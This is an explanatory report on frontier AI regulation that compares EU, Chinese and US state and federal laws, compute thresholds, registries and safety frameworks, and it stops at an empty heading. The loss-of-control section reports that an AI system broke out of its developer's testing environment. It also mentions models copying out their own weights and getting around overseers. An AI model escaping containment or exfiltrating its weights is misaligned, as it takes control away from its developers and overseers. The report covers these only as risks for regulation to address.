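# Regulatory tools for advanced AI and the risks they address

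## What regulators are trying to prevent, and the kinds of tool they have

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. By December 2026, the European Union, China and three American states had laws that apply to such models, and a federal bill was before the US Congress. Under these laws, some officials can do little more than read what a company publishes, while others can demand documents, test a model themselves or fine its developer. Which power is useful depends on how developers make these models and what can go wrong in the process.

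### How a frontier model is made and released

To build an advanced AI model, a developer buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips and runs a training program on them for weeks or months. The program feeds the model a vast body of text, code and images, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that material well. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files and enough chips can run it without the developer's help or knowledge.

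The developer also tests the model during training and before release. Evaluations are structured tests, such as a set of questions about virology or a simulated computer network for the model to break into. In red-teaming, experts probe more freely for ways to make the model misbehave.

Staff at AI companies often use a new model to write code or run experiments before anyone outside the company has access. This internal deployment is difficult for regulators because outsiders can't see it, even though a model connected to its developer's systems can already do damage there.

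A developer can release a model to the public in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets it monitor for abuse, tighten the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight and gives up all of those controls. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies they have downloaded.

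Other companies, called deployers, build products around the model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes one important kind of product, platforms such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code that connect a model to a computer so that the model can operate it. The finished product is called a system, and the same model can be used in both a harmless tutoring app and an agent with full access to a bank's network.

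Regulators can intervene at each stage of a model's development and release. Before training, they can control who gets the chips, or require a developer to register or hold a licence. At the testing stage, they can demand results or run their own tests. They can set conditions at release, and afterwards they can collect accident reports, order changes and impose fines. Fewer of these tools work on open-weight models, since an order to withdraw a model achieves little once thousands of people have downloaded it.

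There is a long-running dispute over whether to regulate AI models themselves or only how people use them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of use-based rules want developers to stay free to experiment, while supporters of model-based rules want the burden to fall on developers so that everyone else can use the technology as they see fit. It finds serious objections to both approaches and warns that use-based rules can be the more onerous. Use-based rules have a particular gap for the severe risks, because if a model causes harm during internal deployment, or after a thief has copied it, there may be no deployer for the rules to bind.

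### Four classes of risk

Deliberate misuse means using a model to do harm. Legislators have concentrated on cyberattacks and on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly identify thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Misuse is hard to regulate by banning a capability outright, because defenders can use a list of vulnerabilities to repair systems and criminals can use it to break into them. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal bill, tries to be narrower by limiting the weapons part of its definition to assistance "not otherwise publicly available", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section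 Summary* (2026). A model that repeats a textbook would therefore not count.

Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developer set, in a way the developer cannot promptly stop. It can cause harm that nobody intended. In a July 2026 statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that a leading AI system had that week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. Her one-sentence account leaves open how much harm followed. Lawmakers have nonetheless responded to such incidents. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that by August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on model containment to the bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that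 hosts AI models.

Stealing a model's weights removes the safeguards that protect other people, because anyone with a stolen copy can run the model without monitoring, customer checks or refusals. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public message board, and people copied them widely. A model that copies out its own weights is a case of both theft and loss of control. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, note that the EU's Code of Practice treats such a model as an insider threat.

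Wider social harm covers damage that spreads through public life, often through many small acts. The standard example is deception by synthetic content. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. CSIS found that all the American state bills it compared cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human involvement, and that most also cover loss of control, but that only the EU framework also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. The American definitions of catastrophe effectively exclude such risks. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a catastrophic risk has to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so a fake phone call would fall far short however many people it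 misled.

### The main laws as of December 2026

The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. The act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", in practice mostly the largest models, have further duties on testing, risk, incidents and security. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories have had to follow the code since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

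California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first of the American state laws to take effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, and to report serious incidents. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. CSIS gives the starting date as January 2027, but this appears to be a mistake, since Kodama and Chen were already describing companies as bound by the law in January 2026.

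Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act into law in December 2025. Legislators had amended the text until it closely resembled California's law, though it requires faster incident reporting and more detailed safety plans. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as the first American state AI law to require developers to retain independent auditors. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure filings and whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2027, and the requirements to have a safety plan and undergo audits take effect on 1 January 2028.

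China regulates mainly through a filing system. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The duty depends on whether the service is public, not on the amount of computing behind the model, so it can cover a small chatbot but not a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

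The United States has no federal statute on the development of frontier models, but the FRONTIER Act would be one. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Republican congressman Jay Obernolte's office, announced its introduction on 23 July 2026. According to a notice carried by Targeted News Service, the Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The Act is still a bill, and its details may change again.

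### What counts as a regulatory tool

A regulatory tool is something a public authority can require or do, while a technique is something a company does to its own model or product. Filtering dangerous material out of training data and monitoring customers' requests for signs of abuse are both techniques. A law that requires a company to do either, or to report whether it does, is a regulatory tool.

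Some words, such as "evaluation", can refer to either a technique or a regulatory tool. When Anthropic tests its own model for hacking skill, the evaluation is a technique. It becomes part of a regulatory tool when a statute requires the test or a government body runs it. For instance, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test models before release. These tests are part of a regulatory tool because a government body runs them, even though the companies take part voluntarily.

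Governments can also restrict AI without a law specifically about it. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to block people who are not US citizens from accessing the frontier model Mythos and its sister model, Fable. The US had no frontier AI statute at the time, and its government had stated a preference for deregulation.

Earlier catalogues classify the tools differently. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) lists five: transparency requirements, audits, regulatory sandboxes (arrangements in which a company develops a system in regular contact with its regulator), the private industry that sells compliance and testing services, and complaints and whistleblowers. All five are ways for an agency to get information. When the list was published, the typical case was a credit-scoring or hotel-ranking algorithm, and an agency that found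 a fault could usually act under existing consumer or discrimination law. An agency that finds a problem with a frontier model may have no power to act on it.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, sorts regulatory approaches by how heavily the state intervenes. Its *Consultation Paper on AI Regulation* (Gutiérrez, 2024) lists nine, starting with the least interventionist. Statements of principle and technical standards come early, transparency mandates and risk-based rules later, and liability last. UNESCO's *Governing AI* (2026) keeps the spectrum from light-touch to stringent and presents the approaches as options for legislators to combine. These approaches are styles of legislation, and one statute can contain several, as the EU AI Act does with at least three.

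Another common way to group the tools is by stage of the model's life. Chip controls and licensing apply before training, evaluations and audits after training, and customer checks and abuse monitoring once the model is on sale. This grouping shows when each measure applies, but it tends to blur the difference between company techniques and government powers.

Regulatory tools can be sorted by the four jobs they do: letting an authority see what is happening, checking companies' claims, limiting what companies may do, and penalizing those responsible when things go wrong. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has provisions for all four. Large developers would register with a Commerce Department official, publish safety plans and report incidents, so the government could see what they are doing. Independent auditors would check compliance every year, and government-licensed verifiers would also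 continually assess the very largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even one used only inside the company. Violations would carry daily fines.

These jobs depend on one another. A power to suspend dangerous models is of little use to an official who does not know that the model exists, and a published risk assessment that nobody checks is only the company's word. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, took "trust but verify" as its motto. SB 53 ended up relying more on trust than on verification. According to CSIS, a July 2025 amendment would have required developers to retain an outside evaluator, but the final text requires them only to disclose whether they used one.

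### From promises to fixed requirements

Tools with the same job can differ greatly in how tightly they bind companies. The loosest is a voluntary commitment, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment and perhaps some lost business. The record is not encouraging. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The 2025 index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B-minus and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. Both sets of grades come from groups that want stricter rules, and they partly measure what companies publish, so a firm that tests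 in private would also score badly.

A disclosure duty requires a company to tell the regulator or the public something, without requiring it to change its conduct. SB 53's provision on outside evaluators only requires disclosure, so a developer that hires none complies fully by saying so.

A duty to have and follow a safety plan goes further. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the statute codifies what major companies already claimed to do. Codifying those claims still matters, because a company under financial pressure could previously drop a safety promise without breaking any law. The weakness is that the company still writes most of the plan. Vague commitments are hard to violate, so the threat of a fine gives cautious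 company lawyers a reason to avoid specific ones.

A fixed technical requirement removes that choice by specifying the result or the safeguard itself. The best-known example was the "kill switch" in SB 1047, a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. It was among the most disputed parts of the bill, and CSIS found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The usual argument against such rules is that they become outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin with mandatory transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing today's test scores or security settings into a statute, but a weaker one against rules that an agency can revise.

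Laws do not always fit into just one of these categories. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets the act's requirements, and can expect more requests for information. The FRONTIER Act would combine a plan with fixed rules. Developers would write their own frameworks, but a Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for their contents.

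## Which developers are covered: thresholds and registration

Every regulatory tool must specify whom it covers. An audit requirement for everyone who trains a model would apply to university groups and hobbyists and give officials more paperwork than they could handle, while a statute that named today's leading companies would miss next year's entrants. Legislators therefore set a threshold above which the requirement applies. Most frontier AI laws base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act use 10^26, ten times as much, a figure that CSIS traces to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023.

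### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, which are the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The 6 is about how many arithmetic operations training takes per parameter for each token. The training program first runs the model forwards to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four.

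Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). Then C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of the SB 53 threshold, so the model would bring its developer under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not under SB 53. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates a similar figure for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

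Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters. A developer can also estimate C from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. If 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, training the model in the example would take about 65 days. Since the developer has to book the chips beforehand, it knows before training starts roughly where the model will fall relative to a threshold.

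### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs to about mid-2025, includes 33 that Epoch believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 for which it could not rule this out. Only two of its numerical estimates are above 10^26 FLOP: 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The number of models above each threshold is certainly higher now. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 projection was about 10 in the slower scenario and about 80 in the faster one.

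These counts grow quickly because the largest training runs are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would be only a tenth of the frontier level about 17 months later. A threshold meant for a handful of companies can therefore cover much of the industry within a few years unless someone raises it.

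### The case for compute thresholds

The argument for compute thresholds has three premises, each partly true: models trained with more compute are more capable, more capable models are more dangerous, and developers can measure compute in advance. If all three were fully true, a law could single out the riskiest models before they exist, which no test of a finished model can do.

There is good evidence that compute tracks capability, at least among models of similar design. Epoch estimated the compute used to train language models from their test scores alone. For models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly accurate for quantities that vary a hundredfold. But Epoch included only models trained reasonably efficiently and excluded "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

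Efficient training weakens the link between training compute and capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the formula took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. A month later DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. Heavy spending on compute doesn't guarantee a lead either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

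Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, further weakens compute thresholds. The small model gains much of the large one's skill at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek did this with R1, using about 800,000 examples to train small open-weight models from other companies. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, had a total training compute of only around 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because the formula doesn't count the compute that went into R1. It still beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

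Training-compute thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses while it runs, which is the main objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). OpenAI's o1 did better on many tasks when it had longer to think, and within months o3-mini, a much smaller model, matched it in mathematics and coding. The mini models were probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A company can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a group is safer than one large model just because each small model took little compute to train. Legislators could try to count the computation used in running a model toward the threshold, but the amount depends on how customers use the model, so nobody could know it in advance.

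The premise that capability tracks risk fails most clearly for small, specialised models. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA bases, using about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data because they feared misuse. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered Evo 2. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent. They also apply only to "foundation models", which must have broad training data and suit a wide range of tasks, so a pure biology model would probably fall outside them at any size.

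Compute is easier to measure in advance than danger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a definition of training compute has to settle. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, and the law must say whether that computation counts. Training runs fail and restart. If a model kept learning while in use, its total would rise indefinitely. Refinement after the main training run once took about 1% of the total, but by 2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20%. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act address this last problem by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). European Commission guidelines also count the generation of synthetic data. If states settle these questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another, and a developer near the threshold would have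 a reason to choose the counting method that suits it.

These are serious objections to treating compute as a measure of danger. They matter less if officials use compute only to decide which developers to look at first, because they can correct mistakes later. The EU's rule allows corrections in both directions. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of advances in efficiency, but could only raise them. More efficient training lets developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds, but the official would need Congress to do that.

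### Testing money or capability instead

Compute thresholds also become too broad as chips get cheaper. Critics of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, predicted that its 10^26 threshold would eventually cover ordinary companies, so its sponsors added a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* questioned fixed thresholds in general. As Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* summarises the report's argument, such thresholds can miss risky small models and overregulate harmless large ones.

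SB 53 nonetheless kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has basic duties, and those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have heavier ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains the combination as a way to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies. Revenue is easy to check against a company's accounts, but a laboratory can build a dangerous model long before it sells anything.

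Spending is a closer guide than compute to what a laboratory can build. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. But it is hard to decide what counts as AI spending, particularly at a company like Google that uses the same engineers and data centres for many purposes.

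A capability test measures the danger directly. A law might apply, for example, once a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would reward developers for not testing, since a company that never ran the test would never trigger the law. They also point out that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that one purpose of regulation is to find out which properties are dangerous. Capability results are better suited to deciding what a developer must do once it is covered and already has a duty to test.

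### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than individual models, much as American law often does in finance. They argue that an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve one product at a time. A bank's products change constantly and depend on how well it runs the rest of its business, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Some of an AI developer's most serious risks also aren't tied to any particular model. A spy could steal a new training technique, or a disgruntled employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, and a rule about the properties of models would not cover either risk.

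Their sample statute would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to this year. Covering companies rather than individual models also avoids having to define a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine existing models, so a duty to report on each new one would depend on how the law defined "new". A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on whatever it has found in any of its models.

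A company could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. New York's law combines the revenue of all affiliates, whether the control is direct or indirect. The FRONTIER Act also combines affiliates, but its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that would exclude a subsidiary the developer owns directly, which is probably a drafting error.

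A more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that covering only the largest developers would then be inadequate, and that they have no very good answer. Their proposal is strongest while a few rich companies make all the most dangerous models, and distillation is one way that could change.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

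The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines these approaches, using compute to determine whether a developer is covered and a financial measure to determine how heavily it is regulated.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | A public report with each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
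| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

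A developer's tier under the bill depends on its revenue and spending as measured at the start of every month, so a fast-growing company would move up soon after it qualified. In New York, the tier depends on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company can qualify many months before it moves up. The bill's definition of spending ignores how a company books the cost, so a company could not reduce its total by moving costs to another line of its accounts. But a developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest one.

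California also hasn't settled which companies to cover. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, treats this as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

### What registration means

Registration puts a company or product on an official list, and the company has to keep the details current. Notification only requires a company to tell the authority about a particular event, such as a model crossing a threshold. Publication makes information available to everyone, but no official has to receive or act on it. A licence is permission, which the authority can refuse.

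New York's registration requirement comes close to licensing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amendment that contains the final text, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. It differs from a licensing law because it gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete and truthful statement, even from a company with a poor safety record.

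### Who files what, and with whom

The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 52 AI Act*). Since developers plan their compute in advance, the deadline can fall before training has finished. The developer must include the information that shows the model meets the condition, and may submit counter-arguments at the same time (DATUREX, *Art. 52 AI Act*). If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it can designate the model itself (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.6*).

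The EU's high-risk database is a separate scheme for finished systems with sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets welfare benefits. Providers must register these systems before selling them, and public bodies must register their use of them. Most entries are public, but those for policing, migration and border control are restricted. The AI Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The database is not designed to show who is training frontier models.

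China has two filing schemes, both run by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion have had to file within ten working days of launching the service. They describe the type of algorithm and where they use it, and submit a self-assessment. The generative AI scheme is more demanding, because in practice companies wait for clearance before launching, so the filing works much like a licence. The regulator listed 302 generative AI services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. Many were specialised chatbots, so these figures are a poor guide to how many Chinese companies train frontier models.

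The United States also briefly had a notification duty. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training or planning to train models above 10^26 FLOP. The reports had to cover the training, the security of the weights and the results of red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the rule was final. No American law has since replaced the order's requirement to report planned training runs.

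New York's scheme focuses on the company. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, will have to file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's trading names, its addresses in the state and three contacts. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% or did so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company only has to name an owner with at least 50%. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change, and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

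The FRONTIER Act would create a federal version with nearly the same contents and the same ownership rules. The large developers it covers would file with the Commerce Department, renew every year and face a penalty of $10,000 a day for operating without a current statement. The department would publish a list of the developers that had filed, without their contact details. The bill doesn't clearly say whether the public would see the owners' names.

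### Two hard cases for a registry

Suppose a company trains a model above every compute threshold and uses it only internally, to speed up its own research. China's schemes would not cover it, because they apply only to public services. The EU's rules might not cover it either. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and Kodama and Chen say the safety rules bind companies whose models are deployed in the EU. A company that planned a European release might still have to notify the Commission early, but one with no such plan would have a good argument for not notifying it.

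New York's law and the FRONTIER Act do better here because they cover anyone who develops or operates a frontier model, whether or not outsiders can use it. The company would have to register if it were large enough, but the filing describes the company without listing its models. Officials would have to learn about the new model from summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, which both texts separately require companies to send them, usually every three months. California also requires these summaries but has no registry.

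A well-funded laboratory with no revenue is a harder case. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product on sale. If such a laboratory trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would count as a frontier developer under California and New York law and the federal bill, and would have to report critical safety incidents. But because its revenue would fall below every threshold, it would not have to register, publish a safety framework or send summaries of internal risks. If it released nothing, it would not have to publish a report on the model either.

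The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap but doesn't close it. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register federally, though it would be far below New York's threshold. The simplest fix would be to cover developers that meet either the revenue or the spending threshold, instead of requiring both. That would not burden ordinary businesses, since the tiers apply only to developers that have begun training a model above 10^26 FLOP. Michigan's spending test or Ball and Ramakrishnan's would also cover the laboratory.

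### What officials can do with a registry

With a registry, officials know whom to question and whose documents to expect. They can easily spot a registered developer that has missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. In an emergency, such as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, they would have a named person to call. Ownership records could show that a foreign investor had bought a large stake. How useful the registry is depends on the authority's other powers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request documents and access to the model, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under New York's law, the office that keeps the list can fine a company for not filing, but it has no power to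 inspect a model.

A complete and accurate registry entry doesn't show what a developer's models can do or whether they are safe. A registry also can't trace stolen or downloaded copies of a model. Its most basic weakness is that it relies on developers to register themselves. A company that miscounts its compute or hides a training run doesn't appear, and officials can't tell from the registry alone that it is missing. Finding such a company takes evidence from elsewhere, such as a whistleblower or the records of firms that sell chips or rent out computing power.

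## Published safety frameworks and transparency reports

A registry shows little about how a company handles danger, so lawmakers in Europe and the American states rely mainly on safety frameworks and transparency reports to learn this. A safety framework sets out what a developer will do about severe risks across all its frontier models. A transparency report describes what the developer found when it assessed one model.

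Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra safeguards before releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The transparency report on its next model would then give the results of the tests for that ability and describe any safeguards the company added. Outsiders need both documents to compare what the company promised beforehand with its own account of what it did.

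### What SB 53 requires

Only large developers need a framework under SB 53, a limit that late amendments introduced, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists ten topics for the framework to cover. Several concern the models:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
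- the safeguards the company applies as a result
- the use of outside assessors
- a review of risks and safeguards before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- the risks of internal use, including a model getting around its overseers

The other topics cover how the company draws on national and international standards, secures unreleased model weights, responds to safety incidents, makes sure staff follow the plan, and decides when to update it.

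Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic information, namely the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators dropped the testing disclosure requirements that had been in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Readers may therefore learn that a model passed its tests but not how hard the tests were.

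Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years so an investigator can still ask for it.

### What the EU, New York and Illinois require

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice calls for the same pair of documents, but they go mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

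| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework goes to | The public, with redactions | The AI Office |
| Report on a model | Published by release | Sent to the AI Office by release, with a short delay allowed in some cases |
| Core of the report | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | A justification for accepting the remaining risk, with evidence |
| Later updates | A new report if the developer substantially modifies the model | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions |

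The code also has stricter content requirements. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do and describe the safeguards for each tier. It must also explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable and estimate when a model will reach a tier that none of its models has reached yet. SB 53 lets a company report its test results without arguing that the model is safe enough to release.

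New York requires a more detailed framework than California, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Before Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, the law firm Akerman compared it to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose their risks and leaves investors to judge them. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because investors can decline to invest, while a dangerous model may threaten people who have never dealt with its developer.

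### How a promise becomes enforceable

Before SB 53 took effect, a company that broke its own safety policy faced at most a claim that it had deceived its customers. Now a large developer that breaks a promise in its published framework violates the statute. If the framework commits the developer to outside testing before every major release and it skips a test, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty without proving that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed.

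A frontier developer commits a separate violation if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, as does a large developer that misstates its compliance with its framework. This prohibition covers blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is exempt, so an honest mistake in a risk assessment would not normally be a violation.

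A company can also change the commitments in its framework. It must review the framework every year, and after any material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this would let a company loosen a commitment, release a model under the looser version, and tell the public up to 30 days after the change. Courts have not yet ruled on whether this is allowed.

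### The case for starting with disclosure

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and the industry has no settled norm for what to publish. The report describes "systemic opacity in key areas". Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, it recommends using the industry's expertise while building independent ways to check companies' claims.

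The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide, *Trust but Verify*, also argues that because AI changes so quickly, rules written early may lock in bad policy, while rules written late may leave people exposed to serious harm. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma because companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies verify their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. The guide is not independent support for the earlier report, since several people worked on both. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, has joined OpenAI.

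### Can companies get away with weak promises?

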